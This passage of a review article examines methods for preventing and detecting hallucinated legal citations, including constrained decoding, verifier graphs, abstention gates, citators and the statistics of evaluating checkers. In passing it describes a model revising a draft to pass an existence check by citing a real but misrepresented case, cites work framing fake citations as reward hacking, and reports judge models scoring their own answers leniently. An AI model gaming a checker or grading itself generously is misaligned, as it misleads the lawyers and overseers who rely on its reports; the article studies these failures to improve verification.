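A legal expert also rated Mistral's answers to 25 of the human rights questions on a five-point scale. Average correctness was 4.40 with ordinary decoding and 4.64 with *CoCoLex*, and average faithfulness was 4.24 and 4.44, respectively. The difference in faithfulness is a total of five rating points across 25 answers, which is too small to establish that *CoCoLex* improves faithfulness, especially with only one rater. AdaCAD, a version of CAD that adjusts α at each step, scored 3.84 for faithfulness.

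It is also unclear how much the confidence weighting helps. *CoCoLex* usually beat a simpler version that fixed λ at 0.5. But λ reaches its upper limit of 0.8 whenever the model is choosing among about ten or fewer equally likely tokens, so *CoCoLex* may have done better partly because it copied less. A test with λ fixed at 0.8 would help show how much of the improvement came from copying less and how much from the weighting.

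*CoCoLex* took 1.51 times as long per token as ordinary decoding on contracts and 1.62 times as long on the human rights questions. These timings contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that the method improves answers without increasing inference overhead, meaning the extra computation needed to write them. *CoCoLex* was still faster than CAD, which took 1.75 and 1.71 times as long as ordinary decoding.

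### Copying a clause exactly

A lawyer who asks for a contract clause usually needs the exact wording, which *CoCoLex* does not guarantee. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find contract clauses and reproduce them in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data. An answer counted as correct only if every character matched. Three open models with four to eight billion parameters succeeded 6% to 19% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger 2026 model, succeeded 56% of the time. Models sometimes changed a word partway through a passage or continued past its end.

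A hard constraint that allowed only text from the contract made results worse. All three small models scored 0%, because the contract did not contain the labels and punctuation that JSON requires. A usable rule would have to allow the JSON formatting and apply the copying constraint only inside each clause.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CopyGen, uses small trained components to decide when to start copying, how much to copy and when to stop. It raised the scores on contracts to between 13% and 35%. Training the models themselves on the task raised the scores to between 90% and 99%, and adding CopyGen to the trained models made almost no difference on contracts. CopyGen also depended on training with similar documents. When the researchers trained it only on scientific articles and code, it did not improve Qwen3-8B's score on contracts.

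For quotations, it may be simpler to have the model choose a passage by number and let ordinary code paste in the text. This would prevent misquotation, though the model could still choose the wrong passage.

### Access, retrieval and context

All these methods need access that most commercial services do not offer. Hard constraints and CAD must change token probabilities at every step, and *CoCoLex* also needs the model's hidden states. Without this access, Maninger and colleagues could not constrain GPT-4o. A law firm would have to use an open model or rely on the provider to apply the constraint.

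An open model with constraints can beat a closed one without them. When the prompt supplied the address, Code Llama 70B with constraints wrote correct code for 72% of the tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-4o without them. Both models are now old. The best recent models need a list of valid citations less, at least for statutes, which they almost never invented in the Thai study. Hard constraints would probably help most with small open models and little-known precedents.

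Users who can change only the prompt can still tell the model to follow a source passage even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this instruction alone raised scores by 3.4 points on one set of such passages, and their decoding method added another 6.5 points.

In the *CoCoLex* tests, the system also started with the right documents, those behind each reference answer, and only had to search within them for relevant passages. In practice, the search may return the wrong case or one that a later court has overruled, and a method that makes the model follow its source more closely would then make the answer worse. *CoCoLex* was less affected than ordinary decoding by irrelevant passages from the right documents. When the number of passages rose from three to ten on the US opinions, its faithfulness score fell by less than 2 points, compared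 with 8 for ordinary decoding.

Even text copied from the right case can mislead. Judges often set out a party's argument before rejecting it. If a judge writes "the tenant argues that the notice was invalid" and then rules for the landlord, a model could copy "the notice was invalid" and present it as the court's decision. A constraint that only requires the model's words to match the source would allow this.

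## Combining checks and deciding when to withhold an answer

Every check described so far misses errors that another can catch, so a working system runs several in order. Exact lookups go first because they take very little computation, and because a program must find the cited opinion before it can compare a claim with it. A model then checks the claims, and a person reviews whatever remains uncertain.

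| Step | Cost | What it cannot see | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Free on CourtListener, up to 60 a minute | Whether the case is relevant; cases missing from the database | Search elsewhere, then mark the citation unverified |
| Search for the quotation | Almost nothing once the program has the opinion | Paraphrases; whether the words are the court's or a party's | Paste in the exact words, or drop the quotation marks and check the sentence as a claim |
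| Check that the law applies | A citator subscription or a dated collection of statutes | Overrulings and amendments missing from the record | Retrieve the law that applies and rewrite the claim |
| Check each claim | At least one model call per claim | Mistakes that the checking model shares with the writing model | Not found: search again. Contradicted: rewrite the claim |
| Human review | A lawyer's time | Errors in statements that the earlier steps passed | Delete the claim or withhold the answer |

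The last step, review by a lawyer, is by far the most expensive. In Demir's CaseHOLD test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.66 per 1,000 questions. Five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour costs $25, which would pay for the model to answer about 38,000 of those questions. Using the model to check a claim against a full opinion would cost more than answering a CaseHOLD question, because the CaseHOLD passages are short.

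Deleting a failed claim is safe only if the rest of the answer does not depend on it. For example, if a system deleted only the exception to the 45-day payment deadline in the services contract, the remaining rule would be false, so it should delete the whole sentence. If the failed claim was the answer to the user's question, the system should abstain. Noël and colleagues propose a simpler approach, in which a low HalluGraph score triggers a new search or human review.

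An abstention is more useful if it includes a reason. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) distinguishes between topics that are missing from its database and topics that are present but lack the detail the user needs. A lawyer who knows that the database lacks the topic can search elsewhere.

### Letting software print the citation

One design prevents many citation errors before any check runs. The search returns a list of records, each with an identifier. The model writes only the identifier, such as "case 2", and ordinary code replaces it with the name, reporter citation, court and year from the record. If the model writes an identifier not on the list, the code reports an error. Unlike token-level restrictions, this works with any commercial model.

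*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested code that prints *Bluebook* citations from structured records. The code made no mistakes on the benchmark, so any errors in the full system came from the language model that turned ordinary text into those records.

In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) measured the benefit for computer science papers by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find 104 papers from descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table shows averages over three runs.

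| Result | Web search | Database, model writes the entry | Database, software writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Incomplete details | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Incorrect details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Paper not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

Database access alone eliminated incorrect details, such as an author's name changed from "Ma'mon" to "Manal". Having software write the entries also eliminated incomplete ones. Neither change did much to stop the model from selecting the wrong paper, because the software prints a complete, accurate entry for whichever paper the model selects. Szeider attributes these errors to vague descriptions and suggests asking the user which paper they meant.

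In law, choosing the wrong source can be the main problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a model to judge 5,140 citations that 15 models gave to legal provisions. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but wrong, and 1.6% did not exist. Printing citations from identifiers would have removed only the non-existent ones, about 3% of the errors.

The design also does not prevent misquotations, misrepresented holdings or citations to overruled cases. It can prevent some wrong pincites if each identifier refers to a passage with a known page.

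### Falkor-IRAC and the veto

Falkor-IRAC, Bose's prototype for Indian law, withholds any answer whose citations fail a check against a graph. IRAC stands for issue, rule, analysis and conclusion, the usual structure of a legal argument. The points in the graph are cases, statutes, legal issues, rules and procedural events, such as a refusal of bail. The arrows show relationships between them, such as one case citing, overruling or conflicting with another, or one procedural event leading to the next. A language model extracts this information from court judgments, so its mistakes can enter the graph.

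When a user asks a question, the system searches the graph for relevant cases and instructs a model to cite only those. A program called the Verifier then returns one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The graph contains every cited authority and shows no overruling, repeal or conflict | The system releases the answer with its citations |
| Invalid | A citation has no valid path in the graph | The model revises the answer |
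| Conflict | Two cited cases disagree and no larger group of judges has settled the point | The system releases the answer with a warning |
| Stale | A cited statute is no longer in force | The model revises the answer |

The request for a revision includes the reason for the rejection. After two failed revisions, the system abstains.

Bose gives the example of a user who has been refused bail by a Sessions Court, a district-level criminal court, and wants to apply again. The search finds three cases, including *Kalyan Chandra Sarkar v. Rajesh Ranjan* (2004), and follows an arrow from the refusal to a new application in the High Court. The model cites *Kalyan* and answers that the user can apply there under section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, but must show fresh grounds or changed circumstances.

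The Verifier finds *Kalyan* in the graph and no later case that overrules it. It also finds that section 439 is not marked as repealed. With no conflicts, it returns "valid" with a confidence of 1.0. If the model had invented the case, the Verifier would have returned "invalid".

None of these lookups compares the answer with the judgment. Bose describes *Kalyan* as requiring fresh grounds after a refusal by a coordinate bench, meaning judges of equal rank, but a lower court had refused this user. The case may therefore not support the advice, but the Verifier would return "valid" either way. The statute lookup in the example also relies on a graph that still lists section 439 of the Code as current. India replaced the Code with the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita in July 2024, so a new application would normally fall under the new law.

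Bose did not compare the system with ordinary RAG, so nothing yet shows that it reduces hallucinations. The tests were also very small. One used 51 Supreme Court judgments and ten questions, on a computer without a graphics processor. Seven questions exceeded the 300-second limit, including all four about bail. Of the three that finished, two ended without a usable answer and one produced two citations, both of which were in the graph. In a separate test, the Verifier recognised eight real cases and rejected two invented ones.

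### Refusals caused by gaps in the database

The Verifier would reject a real case from outside its 51 judgments as a "Possible hallucination", the same message it gives for an invented case. A larger database makes this error less common, but the risk of wrongly withholding an answer grows with each citation. CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the citations in federal appeals briefs. If gaps occur independently, a system that withheld any answer with a citation missing from CourtListener would release an answer with five sound citations only 58% of the time.

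*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) avoids this by recording unmatched legal citations as unverifiable. It points out that a missing source can make a real citation look invented but can't make an invented one look real. A gate could therefore release an unmatched citation with a warning or send it to a human reviewer, and block only citations with positive evidence of an error, such as a volume and page that belong to another case. A warning is more useful to a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription than to someone who can't look the case up.

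### Revising until a draft passes

Revision gives an unsound answer more chances to pass the check. Suppose a checker flags 80% of unsound drafts and 10% of sound ones, and each draft is a fresh attempt. The table shows the chance that the system eventually releases an answer.

| Drafts allowed | If every draft is sound | If every draft is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% |
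| 3 | 99.9% | 49% |

If no authority supports the position the user wants, every draft might be unsound. With two revisions, as in Falkor-IRAC, the system would then release an unsound answer almost half the time, even though its checker catches 80% of unsound drafts.

A model revises its draft in response to the checker's error message, so successive drafts are not independent attempts. If the checker flags a case as nonexistent, the model can replace it with any real case. The answer then passes the existence check, but it now misrepresents a real case instead of citing a fabricated one, and that error is harder to catch. A safer system would run a different checker on the final draft and send answers that needed several revisions to a person.

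### Measured results on abstention

Telling models to abstain when uncertain affects some more than others. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked three small open models for case citations from memory and told them not to guess if uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B abstained 37.3% of the time, Qwen3-14B 30.1% and Mistral 7B only 1.7%. The instruction did not make the citations more accurate, and almost none were correct with or without it.

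Supplying documents does not solve the problem if they are wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a retrieved passage with a plausible false one and found that instructions to abstain failed in small models. An outdated statute in a legal database creates the same situation.

A system can also abstain when its best search result is not similar enough to the question, as the tax system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) does. This catches questions that the collection does not cover, but it would be less likely to catch a passage about "moral turpitude" retrieved for a question about the "moral wrong doctrine".

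Another approach is to train the model that evaluates the answers. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, took 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they made some sets of passages that included the answer and others with the answer and related sections removed. They trained the evaluator to prefer an abstention when the answer was missing. The best training raised its accuracy in choosing the better of two responses by up to 25.6 percentage points. However, a model labelled the responses, and the test did not measure how often a complete system would abstain correctly.

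The clearest legal results come from combining two models. In Demir's CaseHOLD test, the right holding was missing from the answer options in 31% of the items. He accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when pplx-decider, a much cheaper model, chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the system sent an item to a person even though the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

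Demir reports that the share of correct answers barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%, but he counts justified refusals as correct. His figures imply that the gate left at least 35% of the items without a holding, compared with about 23% for Gemini alone.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is *k* times as bad, the harm per 100 items, measured in unnecessary reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the gate, so the gate is better once *k* is above about 1.1. When Demir set *k* to 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. He knows of no study that estimates *k* for legal research.

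### Overruled cases

Claim checks usually miss overruled cases, so a system also needs a citator such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, whose editors label how each later decision treats a case. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two studies in which these services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

Demir and Canbaz also asked models to label 239 such treatments, given the paragraphs where the later court discussed the earlier case. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, at 79.1% accuracy, but it recognised only 21 of the 30 treatments showing that the earlier case was no longer good law. The study used only cases that commercial citators had already flagged, so it doesn't test whether a model would find overrulings that the citators miss.

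The task is also hard when the model has to find the relevant passage. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models given the full text of a Supreme Court opinion could identify the cases it overruled. The opinions had a median length of 17,607 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 73% of the 236 opinions and GPT-5 for 71%. GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for opinions since 1954 but 35% for those before 1882.

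They then named the earlier case and asked the models whether the opinion overruled it, with "unknown" as an option. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and was wrong 55 times, while Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times and was wrong 5 times. Gemini's definite answers were right 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5, but a person would have to review the cases Gemini answered "unknown", which were more than half of the total.

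Free Law Project is building a citator that avoids long texts by using a program to find each mention of the earlier case and showing the model only the six sentences on either side (Gao, 2025, *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*). In a test on about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recall above 90%, but only Mistral Large had precision above 80%.

Gao's test had 15 overruled opinions for every 100 others, but *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) puts the share of cases that overrule another at under 1%. If a checker had 90% recall and 75% precision on Gao's test, its precision would fall to about 17% when only one treatment in 100 was an overruling. A person would then have to check most of its flags.

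The system should also look up the authorities that the cited case relies on, to catch errors like citing *Reynolds* for the *Casey* test, which has been overruled.

### Amended and repealed statutes

Courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events happened, so the current version of a statute is not always the right one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* notes exceptions to this rule, such as newer provisions that fill a gap in the old law.

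*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from Germany. In March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge, although one is available. The order is unlawful because police could not bypass the judge in such cases until August 2017. A checker that looked only at the current statute would reject the correct answer.

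The system reads the date in the question, removes every version of the law not in force on that date, and searches the rest. The table shows how often each model reached a fully correct legal outcome. The last column gives results with the better of two search methods.

| Model and type of question | No retrieval | Web search | Search filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law amended after training | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
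| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law amended after training | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older version applies | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version applies | 35.4% | 63.7% | 81.4% |

Even with the filter, the models' reasoning was fully correct only about half the time on these questions. The models also rarely refused to answer when their knowledge was out of date. Without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 refused none of the 115 questions about recent amendments, although the prompt told it to refuse when it lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22. The questions stated a date, but a real dispute may involve several, and someone has to decide which one matters.

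A collection of statutes needs two dates for each version. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the date a rule has legal effect from the date the official system recorded it. These differ when, for example, a legislature passes a law in June that applies from the previous January. A court can also change what a provision means without changing its text, so the collection should record such rulings too. A program can find changed provisions by comparing the old and new texts, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues did when they sorted Thai provisions into repealed, amended and unchanged.

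Gaps in these records can cause a model to miss a problem it would otherwise have caught. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, which replace one another much as statutes do. Models judged whether an answer cited a standard that had since been replaced. When the record was correct, they caught nearly every such citation, as a simple lookup would.

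The researchers then deleted 24 replacements from the record, so that it listed the old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the two documents alone, but only 1 when it also saw the faulty record. The number caught fell from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 13 to 0 for Gemma 4 26B. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the errors that the record had made it miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had only updated.

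A legal system could avoid this by running the lookup separately, showing the model only the documents, and sending the citation to a person if either the lookup or the model flags it.

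## Measuring whether a checker is reliable enough

A checker with 60% recall could suit one office and be useless to another, depending on how common errors are in each office's documents and how the harm from a missed error compares with the time spent on false alarms.

### From error rates to a decision

Consider an office with 1,000 citations to specific pages, and assume for illustration that 50 of them (5%) are wrong. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning (59.8% recall, 13.1% false positives) would flag about 154 citations, including about 30 of the wrong ones, and miss the other 20. Claude Opus 4.6 (36.5% recall, 4.1% false positives) would flag about 57, including about 18 of the wrong ones, and miss the other 32.

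A law clerk with time for only 60 lookups should use Opus, because checking its 57 flags reveals 18 errors, while checking 60 random flags from GPT-5.4 would reveal about 12. A clerk with time for 154 lookups should use GPT-5.4 and would find 30 errors. Using Opus and spending the remaining 97 lookups on citations it didn't flag would reveal only about 22 in total. At around 100 lookups, the clerk would find about the same number of errors with either model.

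The comparison changes with the share of errors. The last column shows how many more flags someone has to read for each additional error GPT-5.4 catches.

| Citations wrong | GPT-5.4: flags | Caught | Passed | Opus 4.6: flags | Caught | Passed | Extra flags per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 136 | 6 | 4 | 44 | 4 | 6 | 39 |
| 5% | 154 | 30 | 20 | 57 | 18 | 32 | 8 |
| 20% | 224 | 120 | 80 | 106 | 73 | 127 | 2.5 |

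To choose between GPT-5.4 and Opus, the office needs to estimate how much time a lookup takes and how much time a missed error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves, uses 3 minutes for a lookup and 10 hours for a missed error. Each extra error that GPT-5.4 catches takes about 25 minutes of lookups if 5% of citations are wrong, and about two hours if 1% are. Both are less than 10 hours, so GPT-5.4 is the better choice at either error rate. If a missed error wastes only 15 minutes, as it might in an internal memo that a colleague will check again, Opus is better when 1% or 5% of citations are wrong, and GPT-5.4 is better when 20% are.

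The same prices determine whether it is worth reading the citations that the checker passed. If 5% of all citations are wrong, one in 42 of those that GPT-5.4 passes is wrong, and finding each error takes about two hours. A lawyer about to sign a brief should then read them all, using the checker only to decide where to start. If 1% of all citations are wrong, one in 215 of those passed is wrong, and finding each error takes almost 11 hours, which costs slightly more than the error itself.

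Verma measured false positives on all sound citations, but only 36% of the case citations in that collection give a page. The false-positive rate for page citations alone could therefore be higher or lower than 13.1% or 4.1%.

### Why a test's precision does not carry over

The probability that a flagged citation is wrong is easiest to calculate with odds. If 5% of citations are wrong, the odds that any one is wrong are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by the checker's recall divided by its false positive rate, which is 4.6 for GPT-5.4 and 8.9 for Opus. The odds become 4.6 to 19 for GPT-5.4 and 8.9 to 19 for Opus, so 19% of the citations GPT-5.4 flags and 32% of those Opus flags are wrong.

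Test sets usually contain a much higher share of errors than a good model's output. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, whereas the best ChatGPT model that Liu and colleagues tested invented or misnamed only 1.23% of its cases. The table recalculates the benchmark's precision figures for lower shares of errors, assuming that each checker's recall and its rate of false alarms per sound citation stay the same.

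| Checker | Precision in the test | If 5% are wrong | If 1.23% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the search agent | 41% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76% | 34% | 11% |

The share of errors also depends on which model wrote the text. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that on one widely used set of questions, GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its answers and Llama 2 7B in 51.2%. A checker with GPT-5.4's rates would have a precision of 17% on GPT-4's answers and 83% on Llama 2 7B's. The checker's precision therefore changes when an office switches drafting models.

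A good AUC also doesn't guarantee useful flags when errors are rare, because AUC averages over the whole ranking, while a person checking the flags reads only the top of it. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looked for factual errors in peer reviews of research papers, where 4.8% of the comments contained one. In the 5% of comments that its method rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5.5 for an overall judgement, had a similar AUC but did little better than random in its top 5%.

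### What a sound test set needs

Converting the odds corrects for the number of errors but not for how easy they are to find. Test errors are often artificial, and recall on them may not hold for real ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list seven properties that a benchmark should have:

- errors that models made naturally, not ones that someone planted or asked for
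- test labels that people have verified
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes, for checkers that learn from examples
- both contradicted and unsupported statements
- text from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they examined had all seven. Natural errors made the biggest difference in their tests. A detector they trained for the task had an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval, a benchmark whose wrong answers came from a model told to write them. The same approach scored 67% and 66% on two sets of natural answers.

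On the TRIVIA+ benchmark, every detector also did worse on long sources. F1 scores were 9 to 23 points lower for sources over 5,000 characters than for those under 1,000. Five thousand characters is about 800 words, and many court opinions are far longer.

TRIVIA+ does not have a realistic share of errors. Chen and colleagues selected questions that were likely to produce hallucinations so that they would have enough to study, and 35% of the answers contain one. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but the precision figures need the same conversion as those from LePhantomCite.

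Most of LePhantomCite's errors are planted, so it falls short on the first property. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to real filings, and they ask others to add naturally occurring errors. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound on how hard verification is.

### Errors in the answer key

A checker can also score badly because the answer key is wrong. RAGTruth, a popular benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, originally had 86 passages marked as hallucinated in a group of 408 answers. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the count rose to 865 after two people independently re-reviewed each answer.

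Yu and colleagues then relabelled a larger part of the benchmark. They used a model to compare the answers with the old labels, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases (about 58%) where the model's output conflicted with the old label. They left the other labels unchanged after checking 70 of them and finding over 98% correct. That means at most one mistake in 70, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 8%. The unchanged labels also probably include mistakes that both the model and the original labellers made.

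In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three models judged 176 answers labelled clean in RAGTruth and found hallucinations in 74%, 78% and 98% of them. The models may have been too strict, or they may have found some errors that the labellers missed, and it is hard to tell which. The choice of reviewer can change a measured error rate nearly fourfold. In a medical comparison described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

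Using more than one labeller makes the labels more reliable. After two rounds of training, individual labellers on TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

Labels from a model cost less than human labels but can inflate the score of a similar checker. When Chen and colleagues tested a model-based detector, its F1 score was 69% against human labels and 93% against model-generated labels. The model-generated labels were only 75% accurate, so the higher score mostly shows that the detector made the same mistakes as the model that produced them.

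### Models judging text like their own

A model may also be too lenient when it judges its own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In a November 2026 study, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, five of six judges favoured their own answers, but two of the six were harsher on other models from their own family.

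Comparing scores alone can exaggerate a judge's bias toward its own model family, because that family may have written better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses research that separates bias from differences in answer quality.

These studies measure quality scores, so they don't show how many false citations a checker would pass. An office can test that by having checkers from two companies examine drafts from both companies' models, then comparing the results with lawyers' labels. If a Claude checker misses more errors in Claude's drafts than in GPT's, and a GPT checker does not, the Claude checker's leniency toward Claude's drafts is a better explanation than those drafts having errors that are harder to catch.

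### Running a local test

In 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they may verify an AI tool's output less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results" (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). Trying the tool on a few documents provides little basis. A useful test starts with a random sample of the office's own AI drafts, spread over many documents and covering the kinds of work the checker will review.

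Lawyers then label every citation, flagged or not, so that the errors the checker missed can be counted. They do this without knowing what the checker decided or which model wrote the draft. They need the full opinion and a rule for whether a citation to the wrong page counts as correct when another page supports the claim. They may also need more labels than "right" and "wrong." When *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 flags from an automatic checker, 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The other 87 came from differences between sources or guideline versions, much as a legal answer can be correct under an older version of a statute.

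At least two lawyers should label the same citations independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The usual measures of agreement can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two lawyers label 100 citations. Both call 94 sound and one wrong, and they disagree about the other five. They agree on 95% of the citations, but on only one of the six that either lawyer called wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.26. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.95.

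Verma preferred AC1 for this reason. All three analysts agreed on 80% of the citations from briefs, yet a three-person version of kappa was −0.07, while AC1 was 0.85. But AC1 can be high even when analysts disagree about the citations the test is meant to identify, so publishing the counts themselves is safer. The three analysts also had only ten citations in common from each collection. They all agreed on nine of the ten from opinions, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

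Measuring recall takes a much larger sample than most people expect, because only the wrong citations count towards it. The table shows the 95% interval for recall when a checker catches 60% of the errors in the sample.

| Citations labelled, if 5% are wrong | Errors among them | Errors caught | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 9 | 36–80% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
| 8,000 | 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

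A test of 300 citations could not reliably distinguish GPT-5.4 from Opus. A more efficient test is to run the checker on a large batch, then label every citation it flagged and a random sample of those it passed. In the example of 1,000 citations, GPT-5.4 flags 154, of which 30 are real errors. Suppose the lawyers also label 300 of the 846 passed citations and find seven errors. At that rate, all 846 would contain about 20 errors, so estimated recall is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. The interval around that estimate is still roughly 43% to 76%, mostly because the sample contained only seven errors.

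A random sample may contain no errors even if the checker has passed some wrong citations. If 1% of the passed citations were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). After an error-free sample of 300, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 errors in every 10,000 passed citations. In general, when a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size.

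This rule assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster in the same documents. If the 300 citations came from ten briefs with 30 each, and errors within a brief had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would provide only as much information as about 77 independent citations, and the limit would rise to about 4%. Sampling a few citations from each of many briefs avoids most of this loss.

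The office should report results separately for each type of error and kind of document. A checker that catches every invented case and half of the wrong page numbers could have an overall recall anywhere between 50% and 100%, depending on the mix of errors. Some types of error may be too rare in real drafts to measure. Planting extra examples gives a rough estimate for these, but those results should go in a separate column.

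Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, doubts that local tests can show whether a checker is reliable enough. The tests are small, each office runs them differently, and the legal aid programs and judges who have to run them are poorly equipped to do so. Models also change, sometimes without a new version name, so the results become outdated. He proposes shared benchmarks and software that offices can run on their private documents.

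He also argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a fixed collection. He is right about any single brief, since no error rate can show that its citations are sound. But an office's drafts from the past three months are a fixed collection, and the office can use a random sample of them to estimate how often their citations are wrong and how many of the errors its checker catches.

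### How well people catch what a checker misses

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well lawyers find errors in a text that a citation checker has passed. Williams notes that studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how likely a reader is to notice. Expert readers can miss errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer unknowingly filed invented decisions and the trial judge relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

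The checker could make a reader less careful. Suppose a lawyer who reads all 1,000 citations without help would catch 70% of the 50 errors, or 35. GPT-5.4 catches 30 and passes 20. If she reads the passed citations just as carefully, she finds 14 more, for a total of 44. If she trusts the checker and catches only 20% of the errors it passed, the total is 34, one fewer than without it. At these rates, the checker helps only if she catches more than a quarter of the errors it missed.

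Research in other fields suggests this risk is real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of aviation and task monitoring have found that people overlook problems when an automated system does not flag them. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that a University of Wollongong study found "verification drift" in people using generative AI. They were cautious at first but came to place misplaced trust in its polished answers.

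False alarms can do harm too. WORLD's *Bouncing spell check* reports an experiment in which 33 students proofread a business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. Those with the checker made more mistakes because it flagged correct phrases, prompting them to add errors. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) reports a small test in which highlights showed readers which passages might be hallucinated, with the highlights reversed on half of the samples. It found preliminary evidence that unreliable highlights hindered readers on a quiz about the text.

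People do not always correct the mistakes they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of an AI judge. They agreed less with errors planted in the judge's output than with its correct output, but rarely changed their own ratings.

The closest legal evidence is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether a creditor's documents justified a ruling against a debtor who had not responded. With an assistant that cited the documents, reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, and 47% and 48% fewer on two other requirements. They wrongly flagged fewer sound items without appearing to miss more real problems. These results combine cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how often reviewers caught its mistakes.

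An office could measure whether a checker makes lawyers less careful by giving them drafts with known errors that the checker had passed. Half of the lawyers would see the checker's results and half would not, and the office would compare how many errors each group found. The same experiment could test whether lawyers find more errors if they record their own verdict on each citation before seeing the checker's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. However, checking every citation first would lose most of the time that the checker saves.

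No such test would cover authorities that the draft should have cited but did not. Williams points out that nothing in a text reveals a missing precedent, so a reviewer can find it only by repeating the research. Models also have trouble noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a study in which models reviewing a faulty answer key caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

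## Keeping a record that others can audit

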